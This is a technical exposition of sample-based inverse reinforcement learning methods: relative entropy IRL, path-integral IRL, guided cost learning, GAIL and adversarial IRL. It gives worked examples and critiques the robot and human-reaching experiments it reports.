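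The ideal sampler would produce trajectories in proportion to e^{reward}, because the weights in the estimate of Z would then all be equal. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such a sampler is hard to obtain. It would also have to change whenever the learner revised the reward. Boularias and colleagues keep the sampling policy fixed, whereas guided cost learning keeps adjusting it.

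### Three experiments

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racetrack, a grid and the ball-in-a-cup toy. In the first two, they knew the true reward and gave each IRL method 10 demonstrations. Their method inferred the reward without a model, but to compare the learned rewards fairly, they used the true dynamics to compute the best policy for each one.

The racetrack had 5,100 states, each a combination of position and velocity. Speeding up or slowing down worked 90% of the time at low speed and 20% at high speed. The driver earned 5 for reaching the finish line and lost 1 for leaving the track. The main baseline was maximum entropy IRL using a transition model estimated from random runs. Both methods recovered a reward close to the true one, and the resulting policies were nearly optimal.

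That tie is weak evidence about the value of avoiding a model, because the model was unusually easy to learn. The researchers had given the competing method a list of the possible next states for every action, so it only had to estimate the chance of success. Every race also began on the same line, which kept the runs in a small part of the state space. The reward was easy to recover too, because one of its three features took the same value in every state, so in effect the learner had to find only two weights.

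A third method, a version of maximum margin planning that solved each forward problem by trial and error, did worse because it needed many runs. Boularias and colleagues also tried copying the actions taken in the nearest demonstrated states. This approach became optimal after 100 demonstrations, ten times as many as the IRL methods received.

Relative entropy IRL outperformed maximum entropy IRL on the 50×50 grid. Moves succeeded 70% of the time and otherwise sent the agent to a random neighbouring square. The goal, in one corner, had a reward of 1, and about a third of the other squares had a reward of −1. Each run could begin anywhere, which spread the samples thinly over 2,500 squares and made the estimated transition model inaccurate. As a result, maximum entropy IRL failed to learn that the goal was valuable, and the policies based on its reward earned an average of zero. Relative entropy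 IRL found a reward similar to the true one using only 10 random runs in addition to the demonstrations.

This is the best evidence in the paper for skipping the model. The competing method needed a usable estimate of what every action does in every square, while relative entropy IRL needed only an average over whole trajectories. But the experiment compares relative entropy IRL only with a method that used a bad model. Ten runs of 100 steps can visit at most 1,000 of the 2,500 squares, so the demonstrations must have supplied much of the information. How much they supplied depends on the features, which Boularias and colleagues describe for the racetrack but not for the grid.

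For ball-in-a-cup, the researchers recorded 17 human movements with motion capture. Ten successful ones served as demonstrations. The researchers altered the other seven slightly so that the ball missed the cup, then used them as starting points for the search that tested the learned reward. The reward used 29 features, including positions, velocities and whether the ball was in the cup. Each feature had a separate weight in each of 10 overlapping time windows, for a total of 290 weights. After 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to a policy that caught the ball every time in all three repetitions. The trial-and-error version of maximum margin planning needed more samples.

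The result shows that the method can produce a useful reward for a continuous system that is hard to describe with equations, but it can't show that the method found the players' own reward, because nobody knows what that was. Many different rewards might have passed the test, since one of the features was success itself and the search began close to human movements that nearly worked. The researchers also filtered the recordings to agree with their simulator, which is a model of the dynamics even if the learner only runs it and never uses its equations.

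### What the learner still needs

Machine learning researchers call methods like relative entropy IRL "model-free", but Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, object that it uses knowledge of the environment indirectly, because it draws its samples from the real environment. Recorded data alone are therefore not enough, and the learner must be able to run the system, possibly many times. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this repeated sampling as the trade-off for not having to learn the dynamics.

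Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, bound the expected number of samples that a related algorithm needs. They prove that a number proportional to 1/ε² is enough to find a reward under which the demonstrator is within ε of optimal, and a number proportional to 1/ε⁴ is enough to find one whose best policy is within ε of the demonstrator's. Halving ε therefore multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by 16. The proof assumes a generative model, which returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. A simulator can usually do this, but a real robot has to be brought into the chosen state first.

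To compute U/π, the learner also has to know how likely the sampling policy was to choose each action. These probabilities are easy to get if the sampling policy is a computer program, but hard if it is another person. One way round this is to treat the sampling policy as the baseline, which makes the ratio always 1. But then the learner recovers only how the demonstrator differs from whoever produced the samples, so in the stream example, comparing one keen jumper with another would give a weight near zero.

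The researcher has to supply the features, and the reward has to be a weighted sum of them. If someone avoids jumping because it frightens the ducks, a learner with no feature for ducks will explain the avoidance with other features. The trial runs also have to reach the regions the demonstrator prefers, which random actions rarely do in a long task. When outcomes are random, the formula for P lets the probabilities of chance outcomes vary with the reward, as though the person could choose those outcomes. This can distort the recovered reward even with unlimited samples.

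### Sampling near the demonstrations

If random runs rarely produce good trajectories, the learner can start from the demonstrations, which are already known to be good. Path-integral IRL does this by making small random changes to each demonstration. It is named after path-integral control, the branch of control theory it builds on.

Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, simulated a point mass moving across a plane and took one optimal path as the demonstration. They generated 50 variations on it and looked for the cost that made the demonstration most probable within this set:

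P(τ_m) = e^{−S(τ_m)/λ} / Σ_k e^{−S(τ_k)/λ}

Here S is the cost of a path and λ sets the amount of noise. After each fit, the algorithm computed the best path for the current cost, added it to the set and fitted again. The estimated cost improved over the rounds, though Aghasadeghi and Bretl call the results preliminary.

Their version still needs a model. S includes control effort, which the learner calculates by comparing each movement with how the system would have drifted on its own, and that drift is part of the dynamics. The derivation also assumes that the penalty for using a control is inversely proportional to its noise. The formula has no importance weights, so the answer can depend on where the learner sampled.

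Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues applied path-integral IRL to robot arms in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013). They used it to learn which arm position is preferable when many put the hand in the same place, and then to learn a cost for planning grasping movements. A penalty on the weights helped select the relevant features from a larger set. They report better results than earlier algorithms on high-dimensional problems. The demonstrations only needed to be locally optimal, as in Levine and Koltun's method.

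Nearby samples keep the importance weights even. In the earlier example, runs with totals of 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 would have an effective sample size of 2.83 at θ = 3, instead of 1.10. But nearby samples carry little information about anything the demonstrator stayed well away from. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson, in *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC*, ran into this problem when they used path-integral IRL to learn the sensitivity of several soft objects, meaning how carefully a probe should treat each one. If neither the demonstrations nor the variations touched an object, the method could not assign it a meaningful sensitivity. Without guidance, users sometimes pressed only on the least sensitive objects. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson therefore chose the tasks for them, so that in each demonstration the user had to choose between two neighbouring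 objects.

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, also argue that samples near the demonstrations may leave out informative bad trajectories. In their simulations, a point mass had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A path-integral method using 20 variations on the demonstration failed to learn a cost that avoided the obstacles. Mehrdad and colleagues attribute this failure to two conflicting features, so poor sampling may not have been the main cause. Their own algorithm starts with a bad guess at the cost, computes the best trajectory for it, and uses that trajectory as the next sample. It converged in 6 rounds with one obstacle and in 2 rounds with four or five. These samples are more informative because each one shows where the current cost is wrong, but computing them requires a model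 of the dynamics and a new solution to the forward problem in every round.

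## How does guided cost learning work without a model?

Relative entropy IRL draws its trial runs from one fixed policy, and its estimates become unreliable when that policy rarely behaves like the demonstrator. Guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, updates the policy as it learns. After each batch of runs, it revises its estimate of the cost and then retrains the policy to do slightly better under the new estimate. The next batch therefore tends to be closer to the behaviour needed to estimate the cost. The method needs no model in advance, but it fits rough models of the dynamics as it goes and uses them to decide how to change the policy, so it isn't quite model-free.

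### The loop

Finn and colleagues work with costs, so the maximum entropy model becomes p(τ) = e^{−c(τ)}/Z, where c(τ) is the total cost of a trajectory. The learner starts with a controller (the usual word in robotics for a policy that drives a machine), which may be random or roughly fitted to the demonstrations. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the controller on the real system a few times and record the trajectories.
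2. Add them to the trajectories from all earlier rounds.
3. Adjust the cost to make the demonstrations more probable, using the recorded trajectories to estimate Z.
4. Change the controller a little so that it does better under the new cost.

At the end the learner has both a cost and a controller.

In the third step, the learner minimises the average cost of the demonstrations plus log Z. It estimates Z from M recorded trajectories by importance sampling:

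Z ≈ (1/M) Σ_j e^{−c(τ_j)} / q(τ_j)

Here q(τ) is the probability that the controller produces trajectory τ. The method treats each action as having only one possible outcome, so q(τ) depends only on the starting state and the controller's action probabilities, which the learner knows. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the cost and w_j = e^{−c(τ_j)}/q(τ_j), the gradient is

(average of ∂c/∂θ over the demonstrations) − Σ_j w_j ∂c/∂θ(τ_j) / Σ_j w_j.

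The learner moves θ against this gradient, which lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the sampled trajectories, especially those with large weights. When the cost is a weighted sum of features, ∂c/∂θ is a list of feature totals, so the gradient is again the difference between the demonstrator's feature counts and the predicted ones. But the formula works for any cost that is differentiable in θ, and Finn and colleagues used neural networks.

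The classical methods solve a forward problem for every new guess at the cost. Guided cost learning updates the cost during the policy search, so in effect it solves a single forward problem whose cost keeps changing.

### Why the best samples follow e^{−cost}

Suppose only three trajectories are possible, with costs of 0, −3 and −6. These are the three runs from the relative entropy example at θ = 3, with the sign reversed. The values of e^{−c} are 1, 20.1 and 403.4, so their sum, Z, is 424.5. If a sampler picks each trajectory a third of the time, their weights are 3, 60 and 1,210, so the third one dominates, as before.

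Now suppose the sampler picks each trajectory in proportion to e^{−c}, that is, with probability e^{−c}/424.5. Dividing e^{−c} by this probability always gives 424.5, so all the weights are equal and a single run is enough to find Z exactly.

The learner can't sample this way from the start because it would already need to know Z, but a rough approximation helps a great deal. A sampler that picks the three trajectories 10%, 20% and 70% of the time has an effective sample size of about 77% of the number of runs, compared with 37% for the sampler that picks them equally often.

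The improvement is much larger in long tasks. In the earlier bell-curve example, where ten thousand runs had an effective sample size of only about one, the total rewards had a standard deviation of 3. Trajectories from the maximum entropy model score 9 units more on average than the sampled ones, a gap of three standard deviations. If training raises the sampler's average by 6 units without changing the spread, the gap falls to one standard deviation, and the effective sample size rises to 37% of the runs.

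To move the sampler in the right direction, the learner trains the controller to minimise its expected cost minus its entropy, so that it gets a bonus for varying its behaviour. We can rewrite this objective as

E_q[c(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)] = KL(q‖p) − log Z,

where KL(q‖p) is the relative entropy between the controller's distribution and the maximum entropy model. Changing the controller doesn't change Z, so the objective is lowest when KL(q‖p) is zero, which means that q equals p. Without the entropy bonus, the controller would settle on the cheapest trajectory and stay there. The learner would then have no samples to show how quickly the cost should rise on either side of it.

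Adaptation alone does not guarantee good coverage. In early rounds the controller's trajectories may not come near the demonstrations, and then the learner can keep lowering the demonstrations' cost without changing its estimate of Z. Finn and colleagues found that with small batches the objective often fell without limit. They therefore included demonstrations among the samples, so that lowering a demonstration's cost also raises the estimate of Z. To weight the demonstrations, the learner needs to know how likely the demonstrator was to produce each one. This probability is unknown, so Finn and colleagues approximated it with a Gaussian distribution fitted to the demonstrations.

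Guided cost learning also has to combine runs from different rounds. To weight each run, it divides by the trajectory's average probability under all the controllers so far, instead of its probability under the one that produced it. Otherwise, a low-cost run that was unlikely under an early controller could get an enormous weight even if later controllers often produce similar runs.

### Improving the controller with temporary models

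For the fourth step, Finn and colleagues adapted a method from Levine and Abbeel (2014), in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*. It fits a separate linear model of the dynamics at each time step:

x_{t+1} ≈ A_t x_t + B_t u_t + noise

A five-second movement with 20 actions per second has 100 time steps, so the learner fits 100 small models by regression. Each model only needs to be accurate near the states the robot passes through at that time step, which is much easier than learning how the robot behaves everywhere.

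The controller, unlike the helmsman in our earlier example, varies its actions at random, so regression can separate their effect from the system's own drift.

With linear dynamics and a quadratic approximation of the cost, the learner can calculate the best controller exactly. It works backwards from the last time step, using a larger version of the helmsman's Riccati equation. The result is

u_t = û_t + k_t + K_t(x_t − x̂_t),

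where x̂_t and û_t are the state and action on the current path, k_t changes the planned action, and K_t corrects for departures from the path. The learner then adds random variation around this action. The variation is larger in directions where a mistake costs little.

The new controller may take the robot somewhere the linear models are badly wrong. Levine and Abbeel therefore limit how far it can move in one round, by requiring the relative entropy between the new and old trajectory distributions to stay below some ε. Both distributions use the same fitted dynamics, which cancel, leaving only the action probabilities. The learner can then enforce the limit by solving the same linear-quadratic problem with a modified cost,

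c(x,u)/η − log q_old(u|x).

A large η makes the original cost matter less and keeps the new controller close to the old one. The learner tries different values of η until the change in the controller is about as large as the limit allows, which usually takes only a few attempts.

Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, added a rule for choosing ε. If the models predicted that the cost would fall by P but it actually fell by A, the next limit is

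ε_new = (ε/2) · P/(P − A).

If the models predicted a fall of 10 and the cost fell by 8, the limit grows by a factor of 2.5. If the cost fell by only 2, the limit shrinks to 0.63 of its old value. In guided cost learning, the cost function also changes between rounds, and the effect of that change could be mistaken for model error. Finn and colleagues therefore measured both the predicted and the actual improvement with the previous cost function.

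Ordinary regression would need a lot of data to fit so many models. For one of the simulated robots, which had 26 state variables and 7 motor torques, it would need at least 33 runs per round. To need fewer runs, Levine and Abbeel first fit a rough overall model, a mixture of Gaussians, to data from all time steps and several recent rounds. They use this model as a starting point for each regression, so the new runs are needed only to correct it. This cut the number of runs by a factor of 4 to 8. Finn and colleagues used only five runs per round in their simulations.

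Linear models can work for a robot that bumps into things, even though its motion changes abruptly on contact. If some runs touch the table at a given moment and others don't, the regression averages the two cases in proportion to how often they occur, so the control problem is smooth instead of having a sudden jump.

Errors in the fitted models do less harm here than in a method that uses them to predict behaviour. The trajectories come from the real robot, so a bad model leads to a poor choice of where to sample next, but the recorded data remain correct. Still, the controller has to improve for the samples to become more useful. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that guided cost learning, like the guided policy search it builds on, requires repeatedly fitted linear models to describe the system well.

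### Testing the method where the answer is known

Finn and colleagues first tested whether the method could reproduce behaviour drawn from a known distribution. They generated 40 demonstrations of a point mass moving to the origin from four starting positions, then measured the relative entropy between the learned trajectories and the true distribution. A perfect match would score zero. Summed over 100 time steps, the relative entropy was 230.66 when the method used the true probabilities of the demonstrations and 272.71 when it estimated them.

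Estimating the probabilities therefore made the match only moderately worse. Finn and colleagues describe the better result as very close to the true distribution. That seems generous, because the relative entropy is about 2.3 per time step, the same as between two bell curves of equal width whose centres are 2.1 standard deviations apart.

The comparison with simpler versions is more informative. When Finn and colleagues removed the importance weights, the average path was still about right, but the learned behaviour varied far too much. When they removed the entropy bonus, the behaviour did not vary at all. Some path-integral methods also leave out the weights, and the first result suggests that they can recover a typical movement while misjudging how much the demonstrator minds departing from it. However, the test measures behaviour, and a learner can match behaviour with the wrong cost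 function.

Finn and colleagues then simulated three harder tasks: steering around obstacles in two dimensions, reaching past obstacles with a three-link arm, and using a seven-jointed arm to put a peg in a hole 10 cm deep. They compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and path-integral IRL, both extended to use neural network costs. They gave these older methods two kinds of samples, from random exploration and from a controller fitted to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning generally did better, especially on the more complex tasks. Extra samples rarely helped the older methods, because the samples all came from the same distribution.

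This is good evidence for adapting the sampler, since all three methods used the same kind of cost function. But the demonstrations came from controllers that Finn and colleagues had trained with Levine and Abbeel's method, which guided cost learning also uses to improve its sampler. The sampler could therefore reproduce the demonstrator's style of movement, which might not be true with a human demonstrator.

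Finn and colleagues also helped the learner by building in assumptions, penalising costs that change unevenly along a trajectory and costs that fail to fall as a demonstration proceeds. Without the first penalty, the robot never got the peg into the hole. The second makes sense for tasks that move steadily towards a goal, but it would be wrong for pacing up and down or walking for pleasure. Gleave and Toyer count these penalties, the design of the cost network and the use of demonstrations as samples among the tricks the method needs to work in practice.

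### Plates and almonds

The most demanding tests used a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People guided one of its arms through each task 20 to 30 times. The robot then had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack, or pour almonds from one cup into another. It is hard to write a cost function for these tasks by hand. When Finn and colleagues tried to write one for the plate task, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate.

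| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: controller trained along with the cost | Guided cost learning: new controller trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

A plate trial succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the right slot. The pouring figures are the average share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, which works out to about 13 almonds for guided cost learning and one or two for relative entropy IRL. Guided cost learning also needed fewer runs to learn the cost. It used 90 for the plate and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions, while relative entropy IRL used 100 for the plate and 150 for each cup position. Pouring failed when the cost was simpler than a neural network.

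The difference between the last two columns matters more for recovering a person's cost. In the first of them, the robot learned the cost and the controller together at the position where Finn and colleagues tested it. In the second, they trained a new controller at a new position to minimise a cost the robot had already learned. If that cost described what the demonstrator wanted, the new controller should have worked about as well, but in the pouring task only about 5 of the 15 almonds reached the cup.

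Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills, the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, which they attribute to where the samples come from. The learner compares the demonstrations with trajectories it has sampled, so it has no direct evidence about the cost of anything else. The neural network still assigns a cost to every state, but it is only extrapolating in regions without samples or demonstrations.

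While the learner is still updating the cost, it can correct errors in it. If the network gives a low cost to holding the cup at the wrong angle, the controller will start holding it that way, the next runs will include that behavior, and the update will raise its cost. Once the cost stops changing, nothing corrects such errors. Training a controller from scratch on that cost will favor any behavior the network gives a low cost, including things the demonstrator would never do.

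The plate cost did transfer to new positions, but this was an easier test than the pouring task. The network received the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so moving the slot changed its input little. Finn and colleagues also learned the cost using a slot that lay between positions in the demonstrations. In the pouring task, the robot had to find the cup with a camera, and the learned cost had to use the visual features correctly.

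Finn and colleagues report that no earlier sample-based method in their comparison learned a good global cost for these tasks either. They suggest that a robot can still learn from demonstrations if we keep the controller and discard the cost. That is sensible if we only want the robot to pour almonds into a cup, but anyone who wants to know what the demonstrator cares about needs the cost.

### The connection with adversarial networks

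Later in 2016, *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* showed that a version of guided cost learning is mathematically the same as a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces imitations of some data, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given item is real. Researchers train the discriminator to distinguish real items from imitations, and the generator to produce imitations that the discriminator rates as likely to be real.

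If real trajectories have probability p(τ) and imitations have probability q(τ), the best possible discriminator outputs

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)).

An ordinary GAN learns D as a whole. But in IRL, the generator is the controller, so the learner can calculate q(τ) and has to learn only p(τ). Replacing p(τ) with the maximum entropy model gives

D(τ) = (e^{−c(τ)}/Z) / (e^{−c(τ)}/Z + q(τ)).

Training this discriminator means adjusting c and Z until it separates demonstrations from imitations as well as possible. The best value of Z turns out to be the importance sampling estimate from before, and the gradient for c is the same as in guided cost learning. This exact match applies when half of the samples are demonstrations and the learner uses its current cost model to estimate their probabilities. The controller, in turn, tries to minimise the average of

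log(1 − D(τ)) − log D(τ) = c(τ) + log q(τ) + log Z,

which is its expected cost minus its entropy, plus a constant.

The special form of D lets the learner recover a cost. Suppose that jumps over the stream never fail and the demonstrator jumps 88% of the time, while the learner's current policy jumps half the time. An ordinary discriminator should output 0.88/(0.88 + 0.5), or 0.64, for a jump and 0.19 for a walk to the bridge. Training on these outputs makes the policy jump more often. If it overshoots and jumps 95% of the time, the outputs become 0.48 for a jump and 0.71 for a walk, so training makes it jump less often. When the policy reaches 88%, both outputs are 0.5, and the discriminator no longer distinguishes jumping from walking.

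The ordinary discriminator therefore measures how the policy differs from the demonstrator. When they no longer differ, it contains no information about what the demonstrator wants. With the special form, an output of 0.5 means e^{−c}/Z equals q. Since we know that q is 0.88 for a jump and 0.12 for a walk, c must be lower for a jump by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. This agrees with the reward of 2 that maximum entropy IRL finds.

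### Imitation without a reward

Ho and Ermon deliberately used an ordinary discriminator in their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which does not recover a cost. They questioned why a learner should recover one, since doing so takes a lot of computation and the goal is often just to act like the demonstrator.

Ho and Ermon justify the shortcut using the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state, discounted over time. They prove that if the cost in IRL is unrestricted, and a second algorithm then finds the best policy for the learned cost with an entropy bonus, that policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. This is feature matching with a separate feature for every state-action pair. The cost is only a set of multipliers that enforces the match, so a learner that can match the occupancy measure directly doesn't need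 it.

Matching the demonstrations exactly would be a mistake when there are few of them, because the learner would have to avoid every action that doesn't appear in them. GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a smoother measure of the difference between two distributions, which the learner can estimate from how well the best discriminator performs. The algorithm runs the policy, trains the discriminator on individual state-action pairs, and improves the policy in small steps, using the discriminator's output as a temporary cost. As in guided policy search, a limit on relative entropy keeps each step small, but GAIL doesn't fit a model of the dynamics.

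Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrators they had trained on known costs. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance with almost any number of demonstrations. It matched the demonstrator exactly at controlling a humanoid body, while copying the demonstrated actions by supervised learning never got above 60%. On one task, reaching for a target, copying needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL needed about as many trial runs as it had taken to train the demonstrators on the true cost. Ho and Ermon did not compare GAIL with guided cost learning.

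Some of these scores may depend less on the demonstrations than they appear to. Gleave and Toyer warn that a learned reward can produce seemingly competent behaviour merely by being positive until the episode ends. In Hopper, one of Ho and Ermon's tasks, a fixed reward for every step before the simulated one-legged robot falls is enough to produce such behaviour. GAIL's temporary cost is always negative, which is equivalent to an always positive reward, so it encourages the robot to stay upright regardless of what the discriminator has learned.

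*A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes GAIL as the best-known work of its kind and lists several methods that follow the same approach. But GAIL doesn't solve the problem of recovering a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that at equilibrium the discriminator outputs 0.5 in every case. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) observes that Ho and Ermon were interested in the policy and did not analyze the learned reward.

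Adversarial IRL tries to get the reward back. The GAN version of guided cost learning performs poorly in practice, according to Gleave and Toyer, partly because its discriminator has to judge whole trajectories. Adversarial IRL judges individual state-action pairs, as GAIL does, but keeps the special form of the discriminator:

D(s,a) = e^{f(s,a)} / (e^{f(s,a)} + π(a|s))

Here π is the learner's policy and f is the function intended as the learned reward. If training succeeds, D is 0.5 everywhere and f(s,a) equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking action a in state s. At the stream, the values of f for jumping and walking differ by 2, as they should. In a longer task, f(s,a) is the action's advantage, which is the value of the action minus the value of the state for the demonstrator. The action's value includes everything that follows from it, so f depends on the dynamics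 as well as on what the demonstrator wants.

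## Which cost functions can these methods learn?

Guided cost learning can in principle learn any cost that a neural network can represent, and it uses the same cost network at every time step. Descriptions of the method often contain the words "time-varying linear", which refer to the fitted dynamics and the controller. These use a separate linear rule at each time step. Relative entropy IRL and path-integral IRL use a reward that is linear in a list of features, and in their general form the weights on those features don't change over time.

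| Method | Cost or reward | Dynamics model | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy IRL | Weighted sum of fixed features, constant weights | None | Any sampling policy with known action probabilities |
| Path-integral IRL | Weighted sum of fixed features, constant weights | Depends on the version; Aghasadeghi and Bretl need the system's drift | Random variations on the demonstrations |
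| Guided cost learning | Neural network | Linear, fitted separately at each time step | Linear with random variation, different at each time step |

So none of the three is limited to time-varying linear costs.

### What a weighted sum can express

A cost can be linear in its features without being linear in the state. Suppose a person wants to put a hand at some position g on a line, and the cost is the squared distance from it:

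(x − g)² = x² − 2gx + g²

The squared distance to a goal g, (x − g)², is a weighted sum of the features x² and x, with weights 1 and −2g, plus the constant g². The constant makes no difference because it adds the same amount to every trajectory of a given length. If the learned weights are 1 and −6, the person is aiming for x = 3. A cost linear in x could not describe this goal, because it would always favour going as far as possible in one direction.

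However, a weighted sum can't learn a number that sits inside a feature. In their simulated peg-in-hole task, Finn and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a cost of the form

w d² + v log(d² + α),

where d measures how far the peg is from its target. The logarithm falls steeply close to the target, which makes precision worthwhile. A learner could find w and v if a researcher supplied both terms as features, but the researcher would have to know α to write the second one down.

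In return for this restriction, the fitting problem becomes much easier. Relative entropy IRL looks for the weights that maximise

L(θ) = θ·f̂ − ln Z(θ) − Σ ε_i |θ_i|,

where f̂ is the demonstrator's feature count and ε_i the tolerance for each feature. It has a single peak because, as Boularias and colleagues point out, it is concave. The curvature of ln Z equals the variance of the feature totals under the predicted distribution, and a variance can't be negative. In the earlier example with three runs that scored 0, 1 and 2, the variance at θ = 1 is about 0.42. A learner that keeps climbing will therefore get as high as any other, wherever it starts.

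A neural network loses this guarantee. If the cost c depends on a single adjustable number θ, the curvature of the loss that guided cost learning minimises is

Var(∂c/∂θ) + (average of ∂²c/∂θ² over the demonstrations) − (its average under the model).

For a weighted sum, ∂²c/∂θ² is zero, so only the variance remains. For a network, the two terms containing ∂²c/∂θ² can outweigh the variance, so the loss can have several local minima. Two training runs on the same data may then produce different cost functions.

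Importance sampling works equally well for linear and nonlinear costs, which is why Finn and colleagues could use neural network costs with relative entropy IRL and path-integral IRL in their comparisons. The original papers used linear rewards, but sampling did not require them.

Nonlinear rewards also predate 2016. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, learned a reward as a flexible function of given features and inferred how relevant each feature was to the demonstrator. Finn and colleagues note that such methods generally needed hand-designed features, whereas their network could take the robot's raw state as input.

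### Pouring with a simpler cost

Finn and colleagues tested whether the network was necessary by repeating the almond-pouring task with what they call an affine cost. Their usual cost has the form

‖Ay + b‖² + w_u‖u‖²,

where y is a list of features computed by the network, u is the list of motor torques, and w_u is a fixed penalty on effort. The learner adjusts A, b and the network. In the affine version, the raw state takes the place of y, so the learner can no longer invent its own features.

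Guided cost learning got 84.7% of the almonds into the target cup with the neural network cost, but none with the affine cost after 120 runs. Relative entropy IRL also got none into the cup with the affine cost after 150 runs.

Although it is called "affine", the simpler cost is quadratic in the state because of the square, so it could express a target position and how much each kind of deviation matters. It may have failed because the robot has to hold the cup upright until it reaches the target and then tip it abruptly. Under a quadratic cost of this form, the best tilt changes linearly with distance. If the best tilt is 0° (upright) 40 cm away and 100° at the target, it is 50° at the halfway point, where almonds could spill too early. Finn and colleagues don't analyse the failure, so this is only a plausible explanation.

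The result shows that a quadratic function of the raw state was not enough for this task. A weighted sum of features might still have worked if a researcher had added a feature for tilting the cup too early, but the researcher would then have had to design by hand what the network learned.

### The price of flexibility

For the simulated tasks, Finn and colleagues trained networks with about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters on 20 to 32 demonstrations. A network that size can give a low cost to the demonstrated states and an almost arbitrary cost to everything else. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights, but Finn and colleagues found this often insufficient, because some parameters can have a far greater effect than others. They also tried to learn a cost directly from camera images, but found the problem too underdetermined to solve.

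Instead, they relied on the two penalties mentioned earlier. The one on uneven changes in cost applies to both demonstrations and samples:

Σ_t [(c(x_{t+1}) − c(x_t)) − (c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}))]²

If the cost along a trajectory goes 10, 8, 6, 4, it falls by the same amount at every step and the penalty is zero. If it goes 10, 9, 5, 4, the penalty is 18, although both start and finish at the same values. Using this penalty means assuming that the demonstrator's cost has no sharp changes. That is questionable for someone carrying a plate past a metal rack, because an error of a centimetre can break the plate. Finn and colleagues accept that sharp changes are sometimes desirable, but found that slowly changing costs were good enough for all their tasks.

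The penalty on costs that fail to fall applies only to the demonstrations:

Σ_t [max(0, c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}) − 1)]²

As printed, the formula penalises only rises of more than 1, so it is less strict than its purpose suggests. Using it still means assuming that the task moves steadily towards a goal.

These penalties improved the robot's performance, which is a good reason to use them in robotics. They are harder to justify when the aim is to find out what a person wants. Many costs fit the demonstrations, including some that we couldn't distinguish with any amount of data, and the penalties affect which one the learner returns. If the learned cost falls smoothly towards a goal, we can't tell from its shape whether the smoothness comes from the demonstrator's preferences or the researchers' penalties.

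### Weights that change during a movement

A weighted sum is also more flexible if its weights can change over time. Someone reaching for a full glass may care about speed at first and about not spilling near the end. In Boularias and colleagues' ball-in-a-cup experiment, each feature had a separate weight in each of ten time windows. This needs no new mathematics, because the ball's height in the third window, for example, can be treated as a separate feature with a constant weight.

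Researchers who study human movement have developed this idea furthest. Much of their work on reaching uses data from *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011). Berret and colleagues recorded people pointing at a vertical bar from five starting postures and looked for a fixed mixture of costs that explained the movements. For their most typical subject, energy made up 58% of the total cost and joint acceleration 28%.

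In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the movements of two of these people. They divided each movement into equal sections and gave each section its own weights on seven cost terms, including energy, torque, joint acceleration and hand speed. The learning algorithm extends the one that Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti tested on obstacle avoidance. It accepts new weights only if they bring the predicted movement closer to the recorded joint angles and velocities.

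For each posture, Mehrdad and colleagues trained the learner on 10 of one person's 20 trials, then tested it on that person's other 10 trials and on 20 trials by the second person. The table gives the average error in the joint angles.

| Sections | Training trials | Same person, new trials | New person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4° | 10.9° | 11.5° |
| 6 | 6.4° | 7.7° | 7.9° |
| 8 | 5.6° | 7.0° | 8.2° |

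Using six sections instead of one, with no other change, clearly improves prediction, even for a person whose demonstrations were not used for learning. Going from six sections to eight reduces the error for the person used for learning but not for the new person, which may mean that the extra weights are starting to fit one person's habits. The difference is too small to be sure with only one test subject.

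Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) used data from 15 people in a larger study, *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and let the weights change about every two time steps. They fitted 75 costs, one for each person in each posture, then 15 costs that each covered all of one person's postures, and then a single cost for everybody. They compared these with the fixed weights from Berret and colleagues.

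Averaged over the five postures, the errors were 9.7° with 75 costs, 12.5° with 15 costs, 12.5° with the single cost and 15.7° with fixed weights. Mehrdad and colleagues report that the single cost reduced the error by 27.65%, based on an overall error of 11.17°, but their results for the separate postures imply a reduction of about 20%. The 11.17° is identical to the error for one posture in the 75-cost analysis, so it may be a copying mistake. Most of the 20% reduction comes from two postures, and in the other three the error fell by about 2° or less.

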